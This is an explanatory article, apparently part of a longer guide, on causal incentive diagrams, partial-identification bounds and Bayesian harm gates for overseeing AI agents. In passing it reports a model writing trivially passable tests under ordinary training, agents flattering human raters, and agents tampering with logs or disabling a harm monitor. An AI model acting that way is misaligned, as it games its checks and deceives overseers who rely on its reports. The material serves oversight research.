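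If a graph doesn't show whether a decision raises or lowers a variable, the decision's effects on whatever depends on that variable are uncertain too. *Incremental Tradeoff Resolution in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks* (Liu and Wellman, 2013) gives the example of a flu shot, which improves wellbeing by preventing flu and reduces it by causing pain. Without numbers, the graph doesn't show whether the shot improves wellbeing overall, so it also doesn't show how the shot affects anything that depends on wellbeing, such as a decision to see a doctor.

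Renooij and van der Gaag partly remedy this by separating strong influences from weak ones. In their example, antibiotics reduce diarrhoea by curing typhoid but can also cause it by disturbing the gut bacteria. They call an influence strong if it changes a probability by at least 0.30. Both steps of the typhoid path are strong, so together they lower the probability of diarrhoea by at least 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09. Both steps of the gut-bacteria path are weak and together raise it by at most 0.09, so the benefit is at least as large as the harm. The comparison is harder when the paths differ in length, because two strong steps in a row may have less effect than one weak step.

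When a conflict remains unresolved, the method in *Pivotal Pruning of Trade-offs in QPNs* (2013) identifies which influences one would have to compare to settle it, so an overseer could measure only those. Liu and Wellman instead calculate with numbers until the sign becomes clear. On random networks of ten variables, this still took about 70% to 85% of the steps of a full calculation. They suggest that signs have seen little practical use because anyone who has to prepare a complete set of numbers as a fallback may as well use the numbers throughout.

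### Reviewing a design and choosing what to watch

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, recommend using causal influence diagrams to find risks before an agent is trained, when there is no behaviour to measure. Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023) explain in *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* that an auditor can check whether a finished model is unfair, but when auditing a training procedure has to ask whether every optimal model would be unfair.

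Everitt and colleagues apply this test to a university that predicts applicants' grades. In their diagram, race influences which high school a student attends, and the school influences the student's education and later grades. The predictor sees the student's school and gender but not race. It may have a response incentive on race, because the school is a useful observation and race is one of its causes. Hiding the school from the predictor removes this incentive. There is no response incentive on gender, because gender has no bearing on grades in this diagram. In other designs a response incentive is desirable, for example on a shutdown button.

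In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) use the test for instrumental control incentives to compare two training methods. Ordinary reinforcement learning can give an agent an incentive to control all later states and rewards. Their method rewards each action only for its immediate result and for an overseer's estimate of its future usefulness, which removes the incentive to control anything beyond the current step. In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. It learned to write tests that were trivial to pass under ordinary training, but not under their method. The analysis also shows that, under their method, the agent can still gain by making a human rater think well of an action, as in the status report example.

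An overseer can also use these paths to decide what to monitor. An agent might deliberately influence variables between its decision and its score, so the overseer of the report-writing agent could compare a sample of reports with the databases. Other variables can change as side effects. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Only the payment lies on the path to Bob's goal, but Alice would want someone to watch both the payment and the car. Carey's test for "impact incentives" covers both because it picks out every variable downstream of the decision, provided the decision also affects utility.

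### When the graph is wrong or incomplete

A missing arrow can hide an incentive. Suppose the score depends on an automatic log, and the agent can edit that log while it writes its report. If the designer leaves out the arrow from the decision to the log, the test will wrongly rule out an incentive to tamper with it.

Observation may not reveal a missing arrow. In one of Carey's examples, a variable W always copies the decision D, and the utility is W + D. Someone who writes the utility as 2 × D and omits the arrow from W will predict the same data under every policy, but the diagram will no longer show the incentive to control W. Finding the arrow requires changing W independently of D. Kenton and colleagues describe experiments that change one variable, hold all the others fixed and check whether the suspected effect changes.

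The result can also depend on which part of a system one treats as the agent. Carey considers a program that learns to predict each action's reward and picks the action with the highest prediction. If the agent is the whole program and its utility is the real reward, the next state of the environment lies on the path from the action to utility. If the agent is only the part that picks the highest prediction, the path runs directly from the action to the prediction, and any change to the environment looks like a side effect. Both diagrams describe the same physical system. A designer who replaces real clicks with predicted ones should therefore also check how the predictor learned.

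The tests are harder to apply when there are several decisions, because an incentive at one decision can depend on the others. In Carey's example, an agent chooses two digits, one at a time, and a lock opens if both are 9. The agent has an incentive to make the second digit 9 only if the first was 9, because otherwise the lock will stay shut. The tests can still rule out response incentives and instrumental control incentives if we treat all the other decisions as chance nodes.

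The tests also assume an optimal agent. A less capable one may never discover that a flattering report increases its reward. An agent may also do things it has no incentive to do. Farquhar and colleagues note that if developers instil a "character" in a model, the model may exploit flaws in its reward in ways its training did not directly encourage.

Carey thinks causal models of incentives have succeeded in organising research. They show, for example, that manipulating users' preferences and tampering with training data are similar problems, in which an agent has an incentive to control something it should leave alone. Carey calls their application to the design of safe systems a "partial success", since only a handful of practical experiments have used them. The tests are most useful to experts who know where the arrows go but not how strong each effect is. People who know less can't draw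 the graph, and those with plenty of experimental data may be able to measure the property they care about directly.

Carey also sees a problem with measuring the strength of an incentive, because the definitions rest on counterfactuals that experiments alone cannot settle. Carey suggests adding assumptions or finding definitions that are easier to test, and notes that one can often still bound such quantities.

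## Putting bounds on an effect that the data cannot settle

Both ways of correcting the migration log require data on load. If nobody recorded it, we know only that 60 of the 500 databases engineers migrated had an outage, as did 82 of the 500 on which they postponed the migration. These numbers don't determine the risk of an outage if the migration is imposed, but they rule out some values. Statisticians call this partial identification, and the two ends of the remaining range are bounds on the risk.

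### Bounds without assumptions

Suppose someone had imposed the migration on all 1,000 databases. The log records 60 outages among the 500 that engineers did migrate, but not how the other 500 would have fared. Anywhere from none to all of those 500 could have failed, so the total would be between 60 outages (6%) and 560 (56%). The same reasoning for postponement gives between 82 outages (8.2%) and 582 (58.2%).

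Bellot (2023), in *Towards Bounding Causal Effects under Markov Equivalence*, credits these bounds to work by Manski and Robins around 1990. For an action a and an outcome y, they are

P(a, y) ≤ P(y | do(a)) ≤ P(a, y) + 1 − P(a)

Here P(a, y) is the share of all cases with both the action and the outcome, and P(a) is the share with the action. The range is 1 − P(a) wide, which is the share of cases in which people did something else. A longer log of the same kind would not narrow the range.

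Overseers mostly care about the difference between the two risks. At one extreme, migrating has a risk of 6% and postponing 58.2%, so migrating lowers the risk by 52.2 percentage points. At the other, the risks are 56% and 8.2%, and migrating raises it by 47.8 points. The range is exactly 100 points wide, and this is true of any log with two options, because each case leaves the result of one option unknown. The range also always includes zero, since any log is compatible with a world in which the decision makes no difference to any database. Without further assumptions, the overseer therefore cannot learn which option is safer. (The true difference in the example is 11.5 points, in favour of postponing.)

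### Choosing between two ranges

The overseer still has to decide, and can use one of several rules for choosing between ranges. In the table below, regret is how much worse a choice does than the best available one.

| Rule | Migrate | Postpone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest worst case | 56% | 58.2% | Migrate |
| Lowest maximum regret | 47.8 points | 52.2 points | Migrate |
| Worst case must be below 15% | 56% | 58.2% | Neither passes |
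| Defer if the difference could be zero | – | – | Ask an expert |

The first two rules pick migration, which is the wrong choice. Comparing the best cases, 6% and 8.2%, leads to the same mistake. Engineers migrated exactly half of the databases, so both ranges are 50 points wide and differ only in their starting points. Those starting points are the raw outage counts, which are lower for migration because the engineers picked quiet databases to migrate. The rules therefore reproduce the bias in the log, even though they allow for a great deal of uncertainty.

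No rule is best by every criterion. Cui (2021), in *Individualized Decision-Making Under Partial Identification*, calculates ranges for the effect of college on young men's earnings. For one student, the optimist's rule recommends college, while the lowest-worst-case and lowest-maximum-regret rules recommend against it. Cui also lists a rule from healthcare that keeps the standard treatment unless the alternative is certain to be better. In the migration example, this rule would give the right answer if postponing were the standard option, but the wrong one if migrating were.

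More data may not help a cautious rule. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2023) studies a choice between a new policy and the status quo, based on noisy estimates. It proves that the rule with the best worst case keeps the status quo regardless of the data. It also finds that every rule in this setting meets a common minimum standard, which is that no other rule does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one.

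Minimising the maximum regret makes use of the data but may require a random choice. If the overseer migrated a randomly chosen 52.2% of the databases, the largest possible regret would be about 25 points, roughly half of what either pure choice risks. Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification*, give an exact rule for a simple case. A study produces an estimate m of a policy's benefit, with standard error σ, and the true benefit may differ by up to k from what the study would find with unlimited data. If k is at most about 1.25σ, the decision maker should adopt the policy whenever m is positive, as if k were zero. If k is larger, the decision maker should randomise for estimates near zero:

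P(adopt) = (m + k\*) / 2k\*, for m between −k\* and k\*

The threshold k\* is below k and approaches it when k is large compared with σ. The rule adopts the policy above k\* and rejects it below −k\*.

They apply this to a Colombian subsidy for students, and ask whether to raise the cut-off, which is the ability score needed to qualify. For the largest increase they consider, the estimated benefit is about −$6,359 per affected student. The estimate comes from students near the current cut-off, so k depends on how quickly the subsidy's effect can change with ability. If k is about $4,100, the rule is to keep the cut-off where it is. If k is about $12,200, the rule is to raise it with probability 24%. Qiu and Stoye call their choice of limits on how quickly the effect can change "admittedly ad hoc".

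Montiel Olea and colleagues show that, when the ranges are wide enough, infinitely many rules achieve the lowest maximum regret, all of which sometimes randomise. These rules can lead to quite different decisions from the same data. They identify the rule that randomises least, since officials may find it hard to defend a policy chosen at random. An overseer of software has less reason to object to randomising, because random approvals produce the trial data that would settle the question.

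Deferral passes the difficult cases to a person. *Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding* (2021) tests a rule that recommends a treatment only if the whole range of its estimated effect lies on one side of zero. On simulated outcomes based on an infant health programme, with one confounder hidden from the model, the error rate fell as the model deferred more cases. *B-Learner* (2023) applies the same rule but calculates the ranges differently. The rule would defer every case with no-assumption bounds, so it needs narrower ranges to be useful. It also needs an expert who knows more than the log contains, such as an engineer who can check the current load instead of relying on the same four numbers. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement with Human-AI Teams* (2023) makes use of this extra knowledge, since human decision makers often act on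 things the data omit.

### One piece of causal knowledge

Suppose the overseer knows that migrating never prevents an outage. Then the 82 postponed databases that failed would also have failed if engineers had migrated them. Adding the 60 that failed after a migration gives at least 142 outages if engineers had migrated every database. Similarly, the 440 databases that survived a migration would also have survived a postponement. If engineers had postponed every migration, the 82 postponed databases would still have failed, and at most the 60 that failed after a migration would have failed too, for a maximum of 142 outages.

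| What the overseer assumes | Risk if migrating | Risk if postponing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6% to 56% | 8.2% to 58.2% |
| Migrating never prevents an outage | 14.2% to 56% | 8.2% to 14.2% |
| Engineers migrated the safer databases | 12% to 56% | 8.2% to 16.4% |

The choice now flips to postponing, which has the better worst case and no possible regret, and passes the 15% ceiling. But the assumption alone implied that postponing is at least as safe, and the data contributed only the sizes of the bounds. The extra risk from migrating lies between 0 and 47.8 points. If the company would accept 5 points of extra risk to get the new database structure, this range doesn't show whether to go ahead.

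The last row of the table assumes instead that the migrated databases were on average no more likely to fail than the postponed ones, under either decision. If engineers had migrated the postponed databases, at least 12% would have failed, which is the failure rate among those they did migrate. If they had postponed the migrated ones, at most 16.4% would have failed. This assumption leaves open which option is safer, since migrating could lower the risk by up to 4.4 points. But the maximum regret is now 4.4 points for postponing and 47.8 for migrating, so the overseer would postpone. An overseer can check this assumption by asking the engineers how they chose which databases to migrate, even if nobody can recover the loads.

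### Calculating bounds for other assumptions

A more general method sorts databases into four types by how they would respond to each decision: those that always fail, those that never fail, those that fail only if migrated and those that fail only if postponed. Each type may include both migrated and postponed databases, which makes eight unknown shares. The log fixes four sums of these shares. For example, migrated databases that failed make up 6% of all databases, so the shares of migrated databases of the "always" and "only if migrated" types must add up to 6%. A computer finds the lowest and highest risk that any shares matching the log can give. Because the risk and the constraints are all sums of shares, this is a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly. Each further assumption adds a constraint. For example, assuming that migrating never prevents an outage sets the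 share of the "only if postponed" type to zero.

Bellot (2026), in *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds*, establishes when a causal graph leads to a linear program, provided that no connected group of confounded variables has more than two hidden causes. The accompanying software combines assumptions that earlier papers treated separately. In one example, half of a group of people received job training. Of those who did, 70% had jobs afterwards, compared with 40% of the rest. The software calculates how many would have jobs if everyone received training:

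| Assumption | Employed if everyone is trained |
|---|---|
| None beyond the order of events | 35% to 85% |
| Training never costs anyone a job | 55% to 85% |
| Those who trained had prospects at least as good | 35% to 70% |
| Both of these | 55% to 70% |
| Hidden factors change the odds of training at most threefold | 46.7% to 80% |
| Hidden factors change the probability of training by at most 10 points | 62.5% to 75% |

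The data can also refute an assumption. When Bellot assumed that three combinations of training status and response type were enough to describe everyone, the software found no solution, because the data contained four combinations of training status and employment.

Missing arrows can narrow a range a great deal. In another of Bellot's examples, a treatment affects an outcome only through an intermediate variable, and hidden causes may influence all three. The range for the outcome is 27% to 77%. If the hidden causes of the treatment and the intermediate variable don't also affect the outcome, the range shrinks to 47% to 57%. The software found this range in about a millisecond. A more general program, Autobounds, had reached the same answer but was still running when Bellot stopped it after 25 seconds.

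In *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification*, Bellot and Dhir (2026) train a neural network to produce ranges directly from data. They generate many random causal models, draw a dataset from each and train the network to predict the causal quantity from the dataset. Where several models fit the data equally well, the network should spread its prediction over all the values those models give. In tests, its ranges covered the correct interval 99% to 100% of the time. With 400 cases, the ranges averaged 0.63 wide, the same as with a standard sampling method, and took 25 milliseconds to compute instead of 1.5 seconds. All the tests used only two yes-or-no variables, for which exact formulas already exist.

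### Instruments

An instrument is a variable that influences the decision but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. Suppose the company offered a maintenance slot to a randomly chosen half of its databases, and engineers were more likely to migrate if they had a slot. These invented figures are consistent with the original log:

| Share of each group | Slot offered | No slot offered |
|---|---|---|
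| Migrated | 66% | 34% |
| Migrated, then had an outage | 9.6% | 2.4% |
| Postponed, then had an outage | 6.4% | 10.0% |

For migration, the no-assumption bounds are 9.6% to 43.6% in the group with slots and 2.4% to 68.4% in the group without. Because the company assigned slots at random, imposing the migration would carry the same risk in both groups. That risk must lie within both ranges, so the overseer can use 9.6% to 43.6%. The same reasoning gives 10.0% to 44.0% for postponement. Both ranges are now 34 percentage points wide instead of 50, but they still overlap almost entirely. They would be narrower if the offer changed the engineers' decisions more strongly, and if every engineer followed the offer, this would be an ordinary randomised trial.

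Balke and Pearl derived formulas that also compare combinations of rates across the two groups. These formulas can narrow the ranges further, though they don't with these figures. In Bellot's 2026 paper, a randomised offer narrows one range from 15.4%–70.5% to 28.3%–61.5%.

Cui's main conditions are that the instrument is associated with the decision, affects the outcome only through the decision, and is independent of the hidden confounders. In Cui's earnings example, the instrument is whether a young man lived near a four-year college. Families near colleges may differ from families elsewhere, so Cui adjusts for the parents' education, region and other variables. The slot example would fail if slots came with extra staff who also prevented outages.

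*Partial Identification Learning with Categorical Treatments for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) compares the two approaches in simulations of 12,000 cases. Without hidden confounding, ordinary regression methods agreed with the best possible decision about 78% to 93% of the time. Their performance fell quickly as confounding grew, while rules based on instrument bounds remained stable. The bounds stayed correct but widened with stronger confounding, so these rules also lost some accuracy.

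### Limits on hidden confounding

Without an instrument, the overseer can assume a limit on how strongly hidden factors influenced the decision. A common version limits how far those factors can shift the odds of migration, which are the probability of migrating divided by the probability of postponing. Engineers migrated half of the databases, so the overall odds are 1. With a limit of 4, each database's odds were between 1/4 and 4, so its probability of migration was between 20% and 80%. When an analyst reweights the log, each migrated database therefore stands for between 1.25 and 5 databases. The analyst gets the highest risk by giving all 60 outages a weight of 5, which makes 300 outages in 1,000 databases, or 30%. A weight of 1.25 gives the lowest risk, 75 in 1,000, or 7.5%. In both cases the analyst chooses the other weights so that the total is still 1,000.

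| Limit on the odds | Risk if migrating | Risk if postponing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden confounding) | 12% | 16.4% |
| 1.3 | 10.6% to 13.8% | 14.5% to 18.9% |
| 4 | 7.5% to 30% | 10.3% to 41% |
| True risk | 22.5% | 11% |

A limit of 4 is correct here, because engineers migrated 80% of the lightly loaded databases and 20% of the heavily loaded ones. With that limit, both ranges include the true risk but are too wide to settle the choice. A limit of 1.3 gives ranges that both exclude the true risk. They look more useful because they no longer overlap, and they lead the overseer to conclude with certainty that migrating is safer.

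The log cannot show which limit is right, but it does show that the ranges begin to overlap at a limit of 82/60, or about 1.37. The overseer can ask the engineers whether anything missing from the log could have changed their odds of migrating by more than that, and anyone who knows about load will say yes. Montiel Olea and colleagues propose a similar calculation for policy makers, of the largest amount of hidden confounding at which it is still optimal to adopt the apparently better policy without randomising.

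Knowing how common a confounder is can also narrow the bounds. *Bounds on Causal Effects and Application to High Dimensional Data* (Li and Pearl, 2021) describes a drug study that recorded patients' blood type but not their age. Without any assumptions, the recovery rate with the drug could be anywhere from 22.6% to 95.1%. Using the blood types and the fact that 85.4% of the local population is under 70 raises the lower bound to 47.3%. The true value is 75.2%. Over 1,000 simulated cases, this kind of information reduced the average width of the bounds from 0.487 to 0.383. Such information would not help with the migration log. Even if the overseer knew that half of all databases were heavily loaded, the log would not rule out that engineers migrated hardly any of them and that all of those migrations failed.

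### When the graph is uncertain

The overseer may also be unsure which arrows belong in the graph. Algorithms can search data for variables that are independent, sometimes only after accounting for others, and rule out graphs that don't fit. Usually many graphs remain, and more data of the same kind could not distinguish them. Bellot's 2023 paper derives bounds that hold for all the remaining graphs. In an example about signalling proteins in cells, if an intervention inactivates one protein, the probability that three others all become highly active is between 11.2% and 31.2%. Biologists' consensus graph gives a single figure, 18.6%, which is only as reliable as that graph.

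This method assumes that whenever two variables look independent, the graph separates them. The assumption fails if two effects cancel out, as when a drug helps through one route and harms equally through another. Without this assumption, the bounds revert to those derived without assuming anything. The protein ranges also don't account for sampling error, and Bellot does not prove that the method always finds the narrowest possible range.

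Experts can instead list the arrows they are sure of and the ones they can rule out, and leave the rest open. The number of possible graphs grows so fast with the number of open arrows that checking each one soon becomes impractical. *Your Assumed DAG is Wrong and Here's How To Deal With It* (Padh, Li and colleagues, 2025) turns the choice of arrows into a continuous problem, so that a computer can adjust the graph step by step towards the lowest or highest effect. In simulations, the ranges contained the true effect 97% to 100% of the time, but they were on average 2.2 to 2.5 times as wide as necessary. On data from the infant health programme, the range for the effect on children's test scores was 2.4 to 7.2, and the true value was 4.7.

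The method assumes that the data include every confounder, so it would not help with a log that omits load. It could help an overseer who has complete records but doesn't know whether the billing service reads a certain table.

### Whether the action caused an outage

Even with a perfect experiment, an auditor cannot determine whether the migration caused a particular outage, but can limit the possible answers. Suppose an experiment has established that the true risk of an outage is 22.5% after migrating and 11% after postponing. The share of databases that would fail if migrated but survive if the migration were postponed is at least 22.5% − 11% = 11.5%. It reaches this minimum if every database that would fail after a postponement would also fail after a migration. The share is at most 22.5%, which it reaches if no database would fail under both decisions.

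The auditor usually wants a narrower quantity, the probability of necessity, which is the chance that an outage that followed a migration would not have happened without it. The log and the experiment together are more informative about this than either alone. Postponing every migration would have led to 110 database failures. The log shows 82 of these in the postponed half, so the other 28 must be among the migrated databases. At most 28 of the 60 outages that followed a migration would therefore have happened anyway, so the migration was responsible for at least 32, or 53%. The upper limit is 100%, because the 28 might all be databases that survived the migration.

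If migrating never prevents an outage, those 28 databases must be among the 60 that failed, and the answer is exactly 53%. Here the assumption must hold for each database, whereas the bounds on risk needed it to hold only on average among the migrated and among the postponed databases.

*Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (Xie and Li, 2026) narrows such ranges using whatever parts of the graph are known. It adds constraints to a linear program like the one above for each variable that the action doesn't affect. The auditor doesn't need joint data on all of these variables, so one dataset might record load and another the age of the hardware. In 1,000 simulations with six such variables, the average width of the range for the share of cases in which the action makes the difference fell from 0.397 to 0.317. In another 1,000, with one confounder and one intermediate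 variable, the average width fell from 0.283 to 0.242 using the confounder alone, and to 0.231 using both.

The gain can also be zero. In the migration example, recording load leaves the range at 11.5% to 22.5% because migrating raises the risk at both loads. The lower end would rise if migrating raised the risk at one load and lowered it at the other, since the two effects would partly cancel in the overall figures. Load still helps in assessing a particular outage, because the migration caused at least 60% of the outages that followed migrations of lightly loaded databases and at least 50% of those that followed migrations of heavily loaded ones.

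Intermediate variables make the calculation harder because their constraints multiply unknown quantities together. Xie and Li warn that the search may then settle on a local optimum, which is better than nearby answers but not the best overall. This risk matters to an auditor because a search that misses the true extremes gives a range that is too narrow.

### Wide ranges and false assumptions

A gate that used no-assumption bounds would block almost everything. The upper bound on an action's risk is at least the share of past cases in which people did something else. If engineers had migrated only 5% of databases, the upper bound for migrating would be at least 95%, even if none of those migrations had led to an outage. To pass a ceiling of 10%, an action would have to make up at least 90% of past cases. An action that nobody has tried gets a range of 0% to 100%. Postponing also has a wide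 range, so blocking isn't a safe default.

Narrower ranges depend on assumptions that we usually cannot check against the log. The 14.2% minimum for the risk of migrating rests on the plausible assumption that migrating never prevents an outage. The true risk could be lower, because some migrations add an index that relieves an overloaded database.

Sampling error adds to both problems, because the formulas treat the rates in the log as exact. In Bellot's 2026 paper, allowing for sampling error widens one range, based on 1,640 people, from 64.1% to 86.6% out to 62.2% to 88.1%. Most assumptions change a range by much more. For a log of this size, an overseer would therefore usually gain more from recording one missing confounder, such as load, than from collecting many more cases without it.

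## Judging an action by the most cautious plausible theory

Bounds are so wide partly because they treat all possibilities that fit the data equally, however unlikely. An overseer who can estimate the probability of each possibility may get a more useful answer. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a gate in which the overseer holds many rival theories of how the world produces outcomes and weights each one by how well it explains the data. The overseer rejects an action if a plausible theory gives it too high a probability of harm.

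Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. Averaging their forecasts of harm can hide a danger if the member who is right is in the minority. The highest forecast is never below the right one, but it may come from a theory that barely fits the evidence. The proposed rules therefore depend on both how much harm a theory predicts and how plausible it is.

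### Prior, posterior and harm

Suppose an agent wants to change a table, and the overseer doesn't know whether the billing service reads it. The harm event, H, is the outcome the overseer wants to avoid, here an outage within a week. H equals 1 if the outage happens and 0 if it doesn't. The overseer considers three theories:

- A: billing doesn't read the table, and the risk of an outage is 1%.
- B: billing reads the table but usually copes with changes to it, and the risk is 30%.
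- C: billing reads the table and can't cope with changes to it, and the risk is 95%.

The prior is the probability of a theory before the overseer looks at the data. Suppose the priors are 50%, 40% and 10%. The overseer then runs a tool that searches code for such dependencies and is right 90% of the time, and it finds none. This result had a probability of 90% if A is true and 10% if B or C is. The posterior is the probability of a theory after the data have come in:

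P(τ | D) = P(τ) × P(D | τ) / Σ P(τ′) × P(D | τ′)

Here τ is a theory, D is the data, and the sum runs over all theories τ′.

| Theory | Prior | Probability of the search result | Posterior | Risk of harm | Posterior × risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 90% | 90% | 1% | 0.009 |
| B | 40% | 10% | 8% | 30% | 0.024 |
| C | 10% | 10% | 2% | 95% | 0.019 |

### The bound for independent data

The first bound applies when the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, such as results from databases picked at random. The overseer looks for the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability, P(τ | D) × P(H = 1 | x, τ, D), where x is the situation together with the proposed action. If we call this theory τ̃ and the true theory τ\*, then with enough data

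P(H = 1 | x, τ\*, D) ≤ P(H = 1 | x, τ̃, D)

In the example, theory B has the largest product, so the estimated risk is 30%. The table compares this rule with others, assuming the overseer accepts a risk of up to 10%.

| Rule | Estimated risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable theory | 1% | Approve |
| Average, weighted by posterior | 5.2% | Approve |
| Largest product | 30% | Reject |
| Worst theory | 95% | Reject |

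Further evidence can change the decision under the largest-product rule but not under the worst-theory rule. If a second, independent search also finds no dependency, the three theories' posteriors become about 98.8%, 1.0% and 0.2%. Theory A then has the largest product, and the overseer approves the change at an estimated risk of 1%. Under the worst-theory rule, the estimate stays at 95% after any number of searches.

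The proof relies on the true theory eventually having the highest posterior. Given enough independent data, this happens with probability one if the true theory has a prior above zero and no two theories predict the same distribution of data. From then on, another theory can have a larger product only if it predicts more harm than the true one.

The bound is guaranteed to hold only after enough data. If theory C is true, the risk is 95% and the rule's estimate of 30% is far too low. A second misleading search would lower the estimate to 1%. The proof doesn't establish how much data is enough, so an overseer can't tell whether the bound already holds.

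### The bound for dependent data

An agent's observations are seldom independent, because its next action depends on what has happened so far and may change the system. For this case, the overseer ranks the theories by posterior and keeps a set of plausible ones. A theory belongs to the set if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the total posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The estimated risk is the highest one in the set:

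P(Hₜ = 1 | Z₁:ₜ, τ\*, xₜ) ≤ max P(Hₜ = 1 | Z₁:ₜ, τᵢ, xₜ), over all theories i in the set

Here Hₜ is harm at time t, Z₁:ₜ is everything observed up to then, xₜ is the situation and proposed action, and τᵢ is the i-th theory. The bound holds for all t simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ if α is less than δ × P(i\*), where P(i\*) is the prior probability of the true theory. The overseer chooses δ, the acceptable chance that the bound fails.

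This works because data rarely provide strong evidence against the true theory. The probability that the true theory's posterior ever falls to δ times its prior is at most δ. For example, if theory C is true, the chance that its probability ever drops from 10% to 2% is at most 20%.

The overseer doesn't know which theory is true, so the safe choice for P(i\*) is the lowest prior, 10%. To limit the chance of failure to 10%, the overseer must then set α below 1%. All three theories qualify, and the estimated risk is 95%. If the overseer accepts a 50% chance of failure, α can be almost 5%, which excludes theory C and lowers the estimate to 30%.

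This bound holds from the first observation, while the bound for independent data holds only eventually. However, this bound can require the overseer to take very improbable theories seriously. Bengio and colleagues also derive a weaker version that divides the largest product by δ × P(i\*). In the example, with δ at 10%, that gives 0.024 / 0.01, or 240%, which is useless as a limit on a probability.

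### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown average rewards. Each of the ten actions had a random subset of ten possible features. A hidden list specified which features counted, and an action's average reward was the number of its features on that list. Each possible list was a theory, so there were 2¹⁰ = 1,024 theories, all equally probable at the start. The agent updated their probabilities after every reward and favoured actions that it expected to yield high rewards.

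A reward above a certain threshold made the bandit explode and ended the episode. The threshold was roughly the average reward expected from the best action, so the most rewarding actions were also the most dangerous. An episode lasted at most 25 steps and ended early if the gate rejected every action. The experiment tested several ceilings on the estimated risk of each action, and the results are averages over 10,000 episodes.

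| How the gate estimated risk | Result |
|---|---|
| From the true theory, for comparison | Almost no explosions at low ceilings, many at 10% |
| Average over theories | No explosions at low ceilings, frequent ones at higher ceilings |
| Largest product | Very cautious, much like the plausible set with a small α |
| Plausible set, α near 0 | Rejected almost everything, so few explosions and little reward |
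| Plausible set, medium α | Similar to the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
| Plausible set, α near 1 | Rejected little, so frequent explosions |

Even a gate that used the true theory allowed many explosions at a 10% ceiling, because the ceiling applied to each action separately. If every action has a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 steps is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. To keep the total below 10%, the ceiling for each action would have to be about 0.4%.

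The experiment gives no clear reason to prefer the plausible set to a simple average. The formal guarantee also helps little in practice here, because each theory has a prior of 1/1,024. Even an overseer who accepts a 10% chance of failure must set α below about 0.01%, and with α close to zero the gate blocked nearly everything.

In another test, the agent acted at random without a gate. The plausible set overestimated the risk much more often than the theory guarantees. But when α was large, it usually underestimated the risk of actions with a 50% chance of causing an explosion, and most of the overestimates came from safer actions. An overseer who looked only at the overall rate of overestimates would therefore think the gate was more cautious than it really was.

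### What the bounds assume

A real overseer can't count on the conditions that held in the bandit, where the true theory was always on the list, a computer could easily update 1,024 probabilities, and any explosion was obvious.

Bengio and colleagues use coin tosses to show what can happen when the true theory is missing. Suppose a coin is fair, but the overseer considers only two theories, that it lands heads 80% of the time or 20% of the time. Each extra head multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by four, so a lead of five heads multiplies them by 1,024. Because the lead keeps changing, the overseer will keep switching between near certainty in one theory and near certainty in the other. If heads is the harmful outcome and tails are five ahead, the largest-product rule gives a risk of 20%, when the true risk is 50%. Similarly, if a slow reporting query that none of the theories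 includes is going to cause the outage, even the most cautious theory on the list may underestimate the risk.

Longer lists of theories make this less likely but are harder to compute with. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 theories, and a hundred give about 10³⁰. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate the posteriors, and possibly replacing complete theories with partial ones, like the stories people tell about what could go wrong. They leave open how to correct the network's errors and how to stop the agent from learning to exploit them. They also don't limit how overcautious the method can be, since a simple theory may fit any amount of data and still wrongly predict harm from harmless actions.

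The records of harm may be wrong too. Suppose that under one theory H = 1 when an outage happens, and under another H = 1 when the monitoring system records one. As long as the monitor works, both theories predict the same data, so no amount of data can favour either. If an agent disables the monitor, the data will favour the second theory, under which an unrecorded outage doesn't count as harm. A small enough α will probably keep both theories in the plausible set until the monitor first fails. If the first theory also counts tampering as harm, the gate could then block the first attempt to tamper, but this protection may be lost once an attempt succeeds.

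### Scientist AI

An overseer could ask an existing AI model for the probabilities, but that model may have faults similar to those of the agent it is checking. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), Bengio argues that current models acquire goals nobody specified, because they imitate text by people who were pursuing goals and are then trained with rewards for results and for raters' approval.

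Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026), Scientist AI will first be used to estimate the probability that another AI system's action will cause harm, and to block the action if that probability is too high. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and makes a formal case for its safety.

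The central component is the Predictor, a neural network that estimates the probability that a statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, it gives a 5% probability of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. Training moves its estimates towards the posterior, given a broad prior and a fixed set of data. A second component, the Explainer, proposes hidden facts that might be relevant to a question, and the Predictor can average over them.

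Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses the Predictor to compare the probability of harm with and without the release. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives the procedure a 55% chance of working and estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the system withholds it. The guardrail measures the increase in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). On this scale, a rise from 1% to 2% counts about as much as a rise from 33% to 50%, so the guardrail is sensitive to small increases in the probability of rare harms.

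The guardrail differs from the 2024 proposal because it relies on an average over theories rather than the most cautious plausible one. In the billing example, an ideal Predictor would estimate the risk at 5.2%. To use the largest-product rule, an overseer would have to ask for the probability of each theory and the risk under each.

### "Someone said X" and "X is true"

LawZero plans to convert all training data into either facts or records of what a particular source said at a particular time. Only direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven results count as facts. If an agent reports that a migration is safe, the training data will record only that the agent said so.

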